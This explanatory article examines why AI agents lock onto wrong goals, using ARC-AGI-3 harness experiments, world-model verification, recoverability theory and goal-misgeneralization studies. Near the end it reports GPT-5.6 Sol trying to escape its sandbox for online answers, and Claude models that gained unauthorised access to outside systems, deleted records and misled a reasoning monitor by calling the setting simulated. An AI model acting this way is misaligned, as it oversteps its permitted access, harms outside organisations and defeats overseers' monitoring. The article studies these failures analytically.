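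Better memory could help or hurt an agent with a wrong goal. An agent that can see why it chose the goal can notice when the reason no longer holds, instead of taking its past moves as evidence that it had a good reason, which is the self-delusion described earlier. But better memory can also preserve the agent's false conclusions. The rise in the score suggests that the benefits were larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI did not count how often the model held a wrong goal or dropped one.

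In September, ARC Prize ran a larger comparison with GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, at every level of reasoning effort that the model offers:

| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved and long conversations summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

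When Astra had only its own notes, its performance depended heavily on how much it reasoned before each move. With the fuller memory, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered, probably because the model no longer had to work out the game again every turn. On the games Astra solved with both kinds of memory, it used 49% fewer tokens with the fuller one.

Astra's gain of more than 60 points in the bottom row is odd. If "none" means that Astra produced no hidden reasoning, there was none to preserve, so some of the gain must have come from another part of the adapter, such as the way it handles the history. Surprisingly, when Astra had only its notes, it also did better with no reasoning than with a little. A model without hidden reasoning may write more of its reasoning into the notes, which the harness keeps, but ARC Prize does not test this explanation.

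The notes that ARC Prize quotes are compact records of the state of the game. One gives a turn number and the player's position, another maps the controls to places on the screen, and a third lists, in order, the next changes to make. None of them records a goal that Astra had tried and rejected. An agent could keep excellent notes of this kind and still return to a goal it had already refuted.

As mentioned earlier, Astra abandoned far more of its correct rules when it had only its notes than when the harness preserved its reasoning. This is the best evidence that memory affects beliefs and not only scores. It is harder to tell from Astra's play whether it also dropped false goals more readily. With the fuller memory and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That leaves little room for long detours, so Astra either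 rarely adopted a wrong goal or gave it up quickly, but we can't tell which from action counts.

### What to keep when memory runs out

An agent can do well even if it forgets the beginning of a game. The Duck, an agent built by the company Tufa Labs, was one of the early winners in ARC Prize's 2026 competition. According to ARC Prize, it continually discards its oldest messages and keeps only its standing instructions and recent history, so it can play indefinitely. Tufa Labs attributed its gains to better base models and the ability to process images, and found that hand-crafted tools hurt performance.

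Discarding old messages can help or hinder an agent with a wrong goal. The dot collector would lose the early misreading that sent it after the dots, but also the evidence that clearing them achieves nothing. Forgetting might help the agent recover if a chance event early in the game had suggested the goal, but if the look of the board had suggested it, the agent would probably settle on the same goal again.

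Another option is to store the agent's full history but leave most of it out of the model's input. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the competition's paper prize, gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. An agent with such a record can look up every time the board held no dots and check the level count each time. But an agent that is confident in its goal may not run that search.

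The developer Jeremy Berman used a similarly simple arrangement. He gave Opus 5 an ordinary coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of everything so far. 凤凰网 reports that the model scored 96.2% on the public games and finished 24 of the 25 on its first attempt. Its official score of 30.2% comes from other games, so it is not a baseline for this result. Without being told to write any particular tool, Opus wrote 269 programs, including code to read the board in all 25 games, a search function in 23 and a working simulator of the game in 9.

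### Writing the goal into a program

Some designs require the model to write a simulator of its environment. In Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, the model first decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that describes how the objects and their properties change, tests it against what has happened in the game, and uses it to plan its moves. If the game departs from the program's prediction, the model revises the program and the plan.

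*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes more exactly how such a check treats goals. Its agent keeps a description of the game in ordinary language, which can include several candidate goals and half-understood rules. From this description, the agent writes a program with two parts. T predicts the next board state from the current state s and the action a, and R predicts the reward. In games where only finishing a level is rewarded, R contains the current goal hypothesis as a yes-or-no test on the board. In ft09, where clicking a cell changes its colour, the right test is whether every answer cell has the colour that the neighbouring squares require.

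The program passes only if it reproduces the whole record of play. For every recorded move from s to s′ with reward r, it must be true that

T(s, a) = s′ and R(s, a, s′) = r

The second condition can show that a goal is wrong. Suppose this agent plays the small game and its program contains the test "no dots remain". When the last dot vanishes, the program predicts a reward, but the game gives none. The program has failed its check, so the agent has to repair it before making another plan. An agent that keeps its goal only in its reasoning can attribute the missing reward to a delay or a clumsy attempt. Here the software compares the predicted and actual rewards even if the model doesn't, which may be why this design works better than advising the model to check.

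The agent can still try to keep a wrong goal by adding a condition to its test, such as "no dots remain, and the player took them from left to right". But the new test also has to agree with the whole record, so it fails at once if the agent has ever taken the dots in that order. Conditions that fit the record become harder to find as it grows.

A goal that the agent has never achieved passes the check automatically. After the dots are gone, "enter the frame" and "reach the top right corner" both fit a record in which the player has done neither. Courtis and colleagues rely on the planner to separate such goals, a method they call goal-directed falsification. The planner sends the agent to a state that the program predicts will be rewarded, so the agent either finishes the level or obtains a counterexample. This is the positive test strategy discussed earlier, and it has the same weakness.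 If the program includes an unnecessary step, such as clearing the dots before entering the frame, the plan will still succeed, and the agent will go on clearing dots on later levels.

Zeng and colleagues report scores of 98.98% on the public games with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but both scores include replays. For the first, they played every game with Opus, used Fable to replay those that scored below 80, and kept the better result. For the second, they did the same with two levels of reasoning effort. Replaying low-scoring games and keeping the better result raises scores even if the agent doesn't improve. An agent with an even chance of scoring 100 or 0 on each game would average 50 over single runs, and 75 if someone replayed its failures once. Replaying also hides lock-in, because a person who knows the score replaces the failed run with a new one.

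OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the public games with Opus 4.8 and 84.3% with GPT-5.5. Courtis and colleagues present the 78.4% as an improvement from 1.5%, but the 1.5% appears to be Opus 4.8's leaderboard score, which comes from different games. Their comparison of the agent with a reduced version of itself is better evidence.

### Sending the agent where it has not been

A program that fits the record perfectly can still be wrong about things the agent has never tried. OPINE-World therefore keeps count of what has happened each time the agent did a particular thing to a particular type of object. It turns the counts into a priority for further tests:

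priority = 1 − (times the most common result occurred) / (1 + times tried)

In the small game, the counts might look like this after a while:

| Interaction | Times tried | Results | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a dot | 9 | The dot vanished every time | 0.10 |
| Step on the white tile | 2 | The bar vanished once, nothing happened once | 0.67 |
| Enter the red frame | 0 | None | 1.00 |

By this measure, the dot collector has almost nothing left to learn from dots and should try the frame. It can do this without doubting its goal. The mixed results for the white tile are also useful. The games are deterministic, so if the same action has two results, the situations must have differed in some way the agent overlooked. Here the difference is whether the bar was still in place. Once the agent separates the two situations, each has a single result.

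When Courtis and colleagues removed this component, the agent's score with Opus 4.8 fell from 78.4% to 58.2%, and it finished 12 games instead of 20. In g50t and dc22, the reduced agent repeated similar sequences of actions without testing interactions it didn't understand. It completed none of the seven levels of g50t, while the full system completed them all.

In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full version discovered 920 distinct effects of its actions and the reduced version 449, though both wrote nearly all the effects they saw into their programs. Courtis and colleagues conclude that the reduced version failed because it gathered too little evidence, not because it misunderstood the evidence it had.

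This fits the account of the wrong-goal loop, but the counts are weaker evidence than they seem. An agent that completes more levels meets more objects, so discovering more effects may be a result of progress as well as a cause of it. The full system completed 60 levels in these games and the reduced one completed 27, so they discovered about 15 and 17 effects per completed level, respectively. The share of repeated action sequences (6.0% against 14.4%) has a similar problem, because being stuck leads to repetition. The fall in the overall score does not depend on either count.

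Courtis and colleagues also tested a version that sometimes acted on objects at random, but found that this produced too little useful evidence and often disrupted good plans.

An agent can also explore without any idea of the goal. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* mentions graph-based agents for ARC-AGI-3 that record the states they have observed and the moves between them. Such an agent can use this record to return to a known state and try an action it hasn't tried there. It can't lock onto a wrong goal because it doesn't assume any goal. In a deterministic game with a limited number of states, it would eventually reach the winning state.

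But an agent with no goal can't dismiss any detail as irrelevant. Suppose the small game has 100 open cells and six dots. The player can be in any cell, each dot can be present or gone, and the bar can be open or shut, so there are up to 100 × 2⁶ × 2 = 12,800 different boards. With 20 dots, there are about 210 million. Each dot doubles the number of boards, although the dots have nothing to do with winning. In games where the player clicks, each board also has up to 4,096 places to click. Since ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the human action count, a purely systematic search would fail most such levels in an official test. Systematic search makes more sense as a fallback for an agent that has run out of ideas about the goal.

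### How much the program itself contributes

Schema and OPINE-World combine many components, so their results don't show whether an agent needs to write its rules as a program at all. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* tests this by adding the requirements one at a time. All four versions of its agent could write and run code. They differed in what they had to maintain:

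- a description of the game in words
- a working simulator as well
- a simulator that the agent had to simplify from time to time, replacing special cases with shared rules
- a simplified simulator in a fixed format, with programs to check that it reproduced every recorded observation exactly

Each version played the 25 public games once with GPT-5.4 and once with GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort.

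The simulator alone did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the agent that only had to describe the game in words did better than the one with only the simulator at both effort levels. Maintaining a simulator takes time and attention, and planning inside a wrong one can mislead an agent. Prompts to simplify raised the score in all but the weakest of the four settings. The version with the replay check scored highest in all four, though sometimes only narrowly, and it used considerably more resources. A stronger model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than any of these requirements.

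The result suggests that checking a theory against the record helps more than only writing it as code. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking, though, because the last version also received templates and a fixed format. The software instructed the agent to run the checks but didn't force it to. The study also doesn't report how often each version held a wrong goal, so the advantage could come from better rules about objects.

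The same study later ran two of the versions with GPT-5.6 Sol. With the replay check, the agent completed every public level and scored about 99%. At maximum effort, the agent that kept only a description in words also completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. So a strong enough model can complete these games without the imposed simulator or the checks.

Together with the earlier experiments, this gives five results for one model on one set of games:

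| Set-up | GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| Official minimal harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning preserved, old context summarised | 38.3% |
| Berman's coding environment with a log | 73.7% |
| Schema, with weak games replayed | 95.35% |
| Coding agent with simulator and replay check | about 99% |

These runs used different levels of reasoning effort and were not steps in a single experiment. The games were also public before OpenAI released the model, so its training data may have included them. The paper on coding agents limits its conclusion to the public games for this reason. 凤凰网 adds that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get out of its sandbox and look for answers online in 7 of its 25 sessions in Berman's environment, while Opus 5 never tried. The sandbox had no internet connection.

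### Recording what the agent has ruled out

An agent that forgets it has refuted a goal may adopt that goal again. A program does little to prevent this, because it contains only the agent's current theory. When the agent replaces the test "no dots remain" with "the player is in the frame", the new program has no record that the old goal failed or why.

OPINE-World keeps an informal description, stored in files, of the observations behind each hypothesis, the explanations the agent has given up, and the questions it has not settled. Courtis and colleagues removed these files on five games, so that the agent kept its rules only as code. It then needed more actions and more rewriting for each level it cleared, and scored lower. Letting it keep comments in the code closed part of the gap. When the agent failed without the files, the failure often involved something it had tested only a few times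 and could explain in several ways. An agent with a hypothesis about its goal is usually in the same position.

A record of reasons also helps an agent retract the right entries. Suppose its file contains three: the goal is to clear the dots; the frame can be ignored, because it holds no dots; and the white tile opens the bar, because the bar vanished on move 12. If the first entry turns out to be false, the agent should also drop the second, which had no other support, but keep the third, which rests on an observation. Without the reasons, the agent would have to guess which entries to keep. In the retraction experiments described earlier, models sometimes kept what they should have retracted and sometimes retracted what they should have kept.

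Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used lists of this kind in a competition entry. Each agent tests its ideas about a game in short batches of moves, so a wrong idea can waste only a few moves before the agent looks at the result. The agent writes confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, which remain available when its context fills up and a new one begins.

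The entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, using a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any one component, and one submission also switched partway through to weights from further reinforcement learning. There is therefore no separate figure for how much the list of ruled-out hypotheses contributed. The list also carries a risk that wouldn't be visible in the score. If an agent rules out the right goal after a clumsy attempt, the list will keep it from trying that goal again, so each item should include how the agent tested the goal as well as the fact that it failed.

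Committing early to a structure can make later corrections harder. In another experiment with OPINE-World, Courtis and colleagues required the agent to organise its program strictly by type of object. When the agent had sorted objects wrongly while still unsure about them, the repairs sometimes took a great deal of work. This version was also the worst of the four they compared at predicting unseen moves. A looser program, which could keep rules for several objects together, was easier to correct.

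### The dispute over the harness

ARC Prize and OpenAI have drawn different conclusions from the early failures. At launch, when every frontier model scored below 1%, ARC Prize took the scores as a sign of how far AI systems were from human-like adaptability, The Decoder reported. OpenAI argued in July that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion came from the harness settings rather than the model itself. By September the press had taken up the same argument about Sol's successor, for example in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026).

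OpenAI bases its case on results in which the model's score tripled with no change to its weights. Results from Courtis and colleagues also support this case. They compared five harnesses using GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and scores on the public games ranged from 22.2% to 84.3%. A model that scores 84.3% in one harness can infer many of the goals, even if it scores much lower in another.

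OpenAI also makes a good argument that the comparison with humans was unfair. The foundation's human players got the same short prompt as the models, but the humans' reasoning wasn't erased after every move, so they could remember what a key did once they had worked it out. This matters for cd82, where Opus 4.7 learned what each of two keys did but never connected the two observations. If the harness deleted its reasoning between them, the failure may have been more about memory than understanding.

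Memory loss is a less natural explanation for ka59, where Opus held on to a false theory while the targets failed to fill. An agent that forgets its reasoning should find it harder to hold on to a theory. Opus may have kept the theory in its visible notes or inferred it again from the board each turn, but in both cases the evidence against it was in the recent moves.

ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses measure different things. It says the minimal one supplies everything needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. It believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and adds that the shared interface lets it compare models from different companies consistently. The other harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built. Since September, ARC Prize has reported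 both scores.

Scores in the minimal harness rose from about 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December, although the models still had to rely on their own notes. This supports the foundation in one respect, because a harness that preserves reasoning can't account for the rise. The rise also counts against Constantin's headline, since Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the minimal harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% two months earlier. Lost memory doesn't fully explain GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores either. In OpenAI's July result, it scored 38.3% on the public games even with its memory restored, below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

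So the harness was only part of the reason the early scores were low. The dispute matters for lock-in because each explanation calls for a different remedy. If agents kept wrong goals because the harness deleted the evidence, better memory should help them recover. If they had the evidence and misread it, they need something that makes the contradiction hard to ignore, such as the replay check in OPINE-World. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having one model play the same games with and without access to its past reasoning, then counting how many false goals it adopts and how many of those it later drops. OpenAI and ARC Prize have both run these two conditions, but they have published scores rather than these counts.

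## Conditions under which recovery is impossible

Better memory and checks against the record help agents that are able to recover. They can't help if part of recovery is out of reach. An agent may no longer be able to achieve the right goal, because it can't undo an earlier mistake. It may never adopt the right goal, because it doesn't consider that goal possible. Or it may be unable to drop the wrong goal, because training built that goal into its weights. Each barrier could arise in a variant of the small game:

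| Barrier | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | The level can end only while a dot remains, and the agent has cleared them all | An undo or a reset |
| The agent's prior beliefs | Every goal the agent considers involves dots | A way to add new goals |
| The agent's training | The weights send the player to the top right corner, wherever the frame is | Training on levels with the frame elsewhere |

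### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

An environment is recoverable if no early mistake permanently lowers what the agent can still achieve. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, make this precise by comparing two agents. One plays perfectly from the start, while the other plays as badly as possible until time t and perfectly afterwards. In a recoverable environment, the gap between their prospects at time t shrinks to zero as t grows:

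largest value, over all policies π, of |E\*[V\*(h)] − E_π[V\*(h)]| → 0

Here h is the history before time t, and V\*(h) is the best reward the agent can still expect, on a scale from 0 to 1. E\* averages over the histories that perfect play produces, and E_π over those that policy π produces.

Under this definition, a mistake can still take many steps to undo. Suppose it always takes 50 steps to get out of a dead end. That is half of the steps considered by an agent that looks 100 steps ahead, but only 0.5% for one that looks 10,000 steps ahead. The condition is therefore easier to meet if the agent looks further ahead as time passes. If it always looks the same distance ahead, recovery has to become faster and faster.

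An agent's regret is the total reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Leike and colleagues prove that average regret per step falls to zero if the environment is recoverable and the agent's choices eventually become optimal, given some mild conditions on how the agent discounts later rewards. The table shows the difference recoverability makes for an agent that could earn 1 point per step but makes a mistake on step 10.

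| Steps played | Average loss if the mistake costs 50 points in total | Average loss if it halves every later reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

Leike and colleagues apply this result to Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis about its environment at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true for a set period, then updates its beliefs and picks again. If it gave the dots a probability of 0.6 and the frame 0.3, it would probably start with the dots but reconsider after each period. The guarantee holds only if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

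*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which an agent could recover from its mistake only if trees could grow back after all of them had been cut down. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. It learned continuously, and its environment was never reset. As it got better at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment and then earned almost nothing for a long time. A few trees still grew back, so it eventually learned to leave most of them standing. When the researchers stopped trees from growing back once all were gone, the agent again cut down every tree and could earn no more reward, whatever it learned afterwards.

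Recovery is much easier in ARC-AGI-3 because a reset restores the level. However, a reset doesn't restore the moves the agent has used, so an agent that has nearly reached the move limit in an official test can't recover from a wrong goal.

### Why testing everything leads into traps

Exploration is the usual way to correct a false belief, but it is dangerous in an environment where some mistakes are permanent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents that eventually act optimally in every environment a computer could simulate. They assume that the true environment offers no way to earn almost the maximum reward forever. They prove that such an agent explores so much that any event, including its own destruction, is certain either to happen or to become permanently out of reach.

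Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. An advanced agent acting freely in the real world would normally have some way to destroy itself, so losing every such way would mean losing much of its ability to act.

The proof rests on a lemma that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has jumped into a pit ten times, gained nothing, and decided never to jump again. In some possible environment, everything so far would have gone the same way, but an eleventh jump would have earned the maximum reward forever. An agent that never jumps again would not be optimal there, so the agent must keep jumping to meet its guarantee. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying it, it has a 63% chance of being destroyed within 100 jumps and a more than 99% chance within 500.

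The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it only requires the agent to do as well as possible from its current situation. Leike and colleagues point out that once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so they all count as optimal.

An agent that considers what it could lose by exploring can avoid this outcome. But it may stop exploring while its belief is still false, like the shop that keeps charging the worse of two prices.

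The theorem means that more exploration doesn't fully solve lock-in. It doesn't mean that real agents will fail, because no practical agent has to be optimal in every possible environment. An agent can reduce the danger by testing its goal in a simulation first, or by choosing tests that probably let it return to its current state. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a trusted mentor and eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

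### Models that discounted evidence of a real setting

An agent can also be wrong about whether its mistakes are permanent. In an assessment that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access. Actions in a real simulation could have been erased afterwards, but these affected other organisations, and in one incident the model deleted records.

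The models pursued their assigned goal of finding a hidden piece of information, and Anthropic found no sign that they had any other. But they were wrong about the setting, though not all in the same way.

The clearest case is an internal research model that spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, although most of its evidence suggested the internet was real. When it realised its mistake, it stopped the attack at once. This may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the record of the same run.

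Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, but Anthropic doubts that this belief explains its actions. When the researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the setting was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same results without the preceding conversation, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that what the model was already doing influenced how it interpreted the evidence.

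Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic reran the model with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled a monitoring system that Anthropic tested. The system checks models' reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour, but it missed this incident because it classified the setting as simulated based on that reasoning. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models described the setting as simulated before causing harm, which was true in this test.

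### Goals that the agent doesn't consider

An agent that gives a goal zero probability can never learn that the goal is right. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a number that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays zero whatever the agent observes.

Suppose an agent in the small game considers only A ("clear the dots"), B ("enter the frame") and C ("stand on the white tile"), but in this variant the real goal is something else. It tries each goal once, carefully enough that an attempt at the right goal would have only a 2% chance of failing. All three attempts fail. Each failure counts equally against the goal it tested, so the agent ends up with exactly the beliefs it started with. The result is different if it sets aside 1% for goals it hasn't thought of:

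| Beliefs | A | B | C | Another goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, with nothing set aside | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| After one failure at each goal | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| At the start, with 1% set aside | 0.594 | 0.297 | 0.099 | 0.01 |
| After one failure at each goal | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| After two failures at each goal | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.96 |

An agent that hasn't ruled out any goals could cycle through the same three indefinitely. It would look open-minded because it keeps changing its goal. An agent that has ruled out all three still doesn't know the right goal, but it has good reason to look for new ones.

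A language model can generate almost any description, so it probably gives very few goals a probability of exactly zero. In practice, though, it may never generate the right goal. Someone can often solve this problem by supplying the missing idea, as when the robot agents described earlier learned the hidden cause of a failure.

### A prior that prevents its own correction

An agent may be unable to recover even if it gives every possibility some probability. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that gives a positive probability to every environment a computer could simulate. They show that some starting beliefs, which they call a dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy, however bad.

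The agent's prior gives a high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, but gives no reward forever after a single deviation. While the agent follows the policy, its observations are the same as they would be in a normal environment, so they never count as evidence against this one. A single deviation could show that the penalty doesn't exist, but the agent considers that test too risky because it believes it would probably lose all future reward.

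A number ε in the prior sets how little reward the agent must expect from the policy before it will disobey. While the agent follows the policy, it gives a probability of 1/(1 + ε) to the threat that disobeying will bring no further reward. If ε is 0.1, this probability is 91%. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects at most 0.09 from disobeying, and it won't disobey while it expects more than 0.1 from obeying. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that predicts a sequence of zeros and ones but follows a policy that gets only every third digit right. The agent keeps the policy, although random guessing would be right half the time.

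This is an extreme form of the trap that made beekeepers avoid harmless bees. Leike and Hutter built the prior to show what can go wrong, and they call it unnatural. It would also have less effect in a game with sparse feedback, because an agent that has earned nothing and no longer expects its policy to earn anything has little to lose by deviating from it. An agent that still believes its next attempt will succeed would be more likely to stay on its policy under this prior.

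Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration that doesn't depend on the agent's own estimate of what is worthwhile. This can correct a false belief that an action is dangerous, but it also makes the agent try actions that it correctly believes are dangerous. The conflict largely disappears in environments where every state remains reachable. Leike and Hutter note that in a broad class of these environments, even an ordinary Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally, provided its planning horizon keeps growing.

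### What an agent learns when the truth is missing

If none of an agent's hypotheses is true, more evidence leads it to the one that fits least badly. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) applies this to an agent that chooses its own actions. If the agent's behaviour settles down, its beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that best predict the results of the actions it takes. A hypothesis can make terrible predictions about other actions without the agent believing it any less.

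In one example, an instructor watches a student perform, gives praise or criticism, and watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent, so the feedback has no effect. A very good or very bad performance is usually followed by a more ordinary one. The instructor doesn't consider that performance could change without feedback, and assumes that any change comes from it.

The instructor praises performances above a threshold and criticises the rest. Esponda and Pouzo's formulas give the beliefs that result from each threshold. The numbers in the table are in standard deviations of performance, and the average performance is 0.

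| Threshold for praise | Believed effect of criticism | Believed effect of praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| 1 | +0.29 | −1.53 |
| 2 | +0.06 | −2.37 |

The instructor wrongly concludes that criticism helps and praise hurts, so he or she raises the threshold for praise. Praise then follows only exceptional performances, which are followed by even larger falls, so it looks more harmful. The instructor stops raising the threshold only because criticising good work harms the instructor's reputation. As that harm approaches zero, the instructor ends up criticising everyone.

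A player could correct a self-confirming belief by trying the action they avoid, but the instructor tries both praise and criticism and still learns the wrong lesson. Esponda and Pouzo note that the instructor would learn the truth with a model that allowed the first performance to have less influence on the second. Similarly, an agent that explains everything in terms of dots may try many versions of its goal and settle on the best one, but it needs a different kind of hypothesis to recover.

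### Goals that training builds in

In the cases so far, the agent has beliefs about its goal that evidence could in principle change, but a goal that comes from training may not be a belief at all. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level.

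The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward. The agent's network had no memory, and its weights stayed fixed during the test, so failing to get the coin could not change what it did next.

Putting the coin in random places on just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The levels already had many different layouts, but that variety had not been enough to prevent it.

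In another test, Langosco and colleagues let the player pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent did so all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Training had thus produced different substitutes for the coin in the agent's actions and in the critic's estimates.

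In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and it earned reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in its inventory display.

Recovery might become possible if the agent continues to learn. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE generalised to the correct goal after it continued learning on levels where the coin had been moved, although it received no information about rewards on those levels.

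### Following a bad guide despite penalties

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that, unlike the CoinRun agent, saw signs that it was failing. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow this partner and remember the route after the partner left.

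The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the evidence it needed to stop.

This agent could learn during a game, because it remembered a new order each time. But it evidently did not treat "follow the partner" as something to learn about, probably because its partners in training were always right, so it never had to abandon one after a penalty. The agent's original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

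Changing the training conditions did remove the problem in another of Shah and colleagues' experiments. An agent earned points by collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. One version trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. A version trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

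A prompt can have a similar effect on a language model without changing its weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of asking the user for the unknown values in a sum such as x + y − 3 and then working it out. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When a sum had none, the model still asked questions such as "What's 6?", as though it had to ask something. A wrong goal that comes from prompting should be easier to remove, since someone can add an example with no unknowns to the prompt.

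### Training that looks for the agent's worst levels

Ordinary training can miss a wrong goal when the levels that would expose it are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with a mouse that should find cheese but may learn to run to the corner where the cheese usually is. If the cheese is elsewhere on 1% of training levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner scores 99% of the maximum reward, because it earns nothing on those levels and full reward on the rest. Training that stops once the score is within two percentage points of the maximum may well accept this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere on 95% of levels after deployment, the mouse's score falls to 5%.

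Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of revealing levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. They show that training may produce such an agent, but not that it will. Langosco and colleagues' result with 2% of levels suggests that a few revealing levels can be enough to prevent this in practice.

The alternative is to let an opponent choose the training levels. The opponent looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest:

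regret on a level = best possible reward − the agent's reward

The agent trains to minimize its maximum regret. If it ignores the cheese, the opponent can keep moving the cheese away from the corner until ignoring it is no longer a good strategy. Nobody has to predict which wrong goal the agent might learn. Choosing the levels with the lowest reward wouldn't work as well, because the opponent could pick levels where even a perfect agent would get little reward.

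An agent whose maximum regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible will also score within that margin of the best score on any mixture of the same levels. This guarantee assumes that the opponent can find the worst levels, or nearly the worst, and that the training software can create levels with the cheese elsewhere and reward the agent correctly on them. The opponent can't move the cheese if the designers didn't think to make it movable.

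In maze experiments, agents trained on randomly chosen levels learned wrong goals, and agents trained with regret-based methods did so less often. Some agents trained with regret-based methods still failed because current methods don't always find the levels where an agent does worst, though failures were less common with the more advanced methods.

### Whether these agents have goals at all

Shah and colleagues define a system as having a goal if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well. The system doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to achieve it, and several goals may fit the same behaviour. A sceptic could object that the CoinRun agent has no goal, only a habit of moving right and jumping over things, and Shah and colleagues accept part of this objection.

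Langosco and colleagues offer a test that can give evidence against an agent having a goal. They compare how well two kinds of explanation predict the agent's moves, one in which it is trying to reach a particular place and one in which it follows a fixed rule with no aim. They tried this on simulated agents in a small maze. For an agent that reliably went to where the goal used to be, the test gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was only 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

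The test works in a small maze where the only candidate goals are places to reach. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to say in advance which goals to consider. The CoinRun agent's actions also conflict with its critic, which supports the sceptic, because a system with a single goal should not value one place and run past it to another.

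The word "goal" helps predict what such an agent will do on a new level, but it is misleading if it suggests that the agent adopted the goal for a reason and could reconsider it. The CoinRun agent is not locked in as defined earlier, because it has no hypothesis to test or drop. The agent with the bad guide is closer to lock-in, since it had the evidence and could learn some things from experience, but the experiment doesn't show that it ever considered whether to follow the guide.

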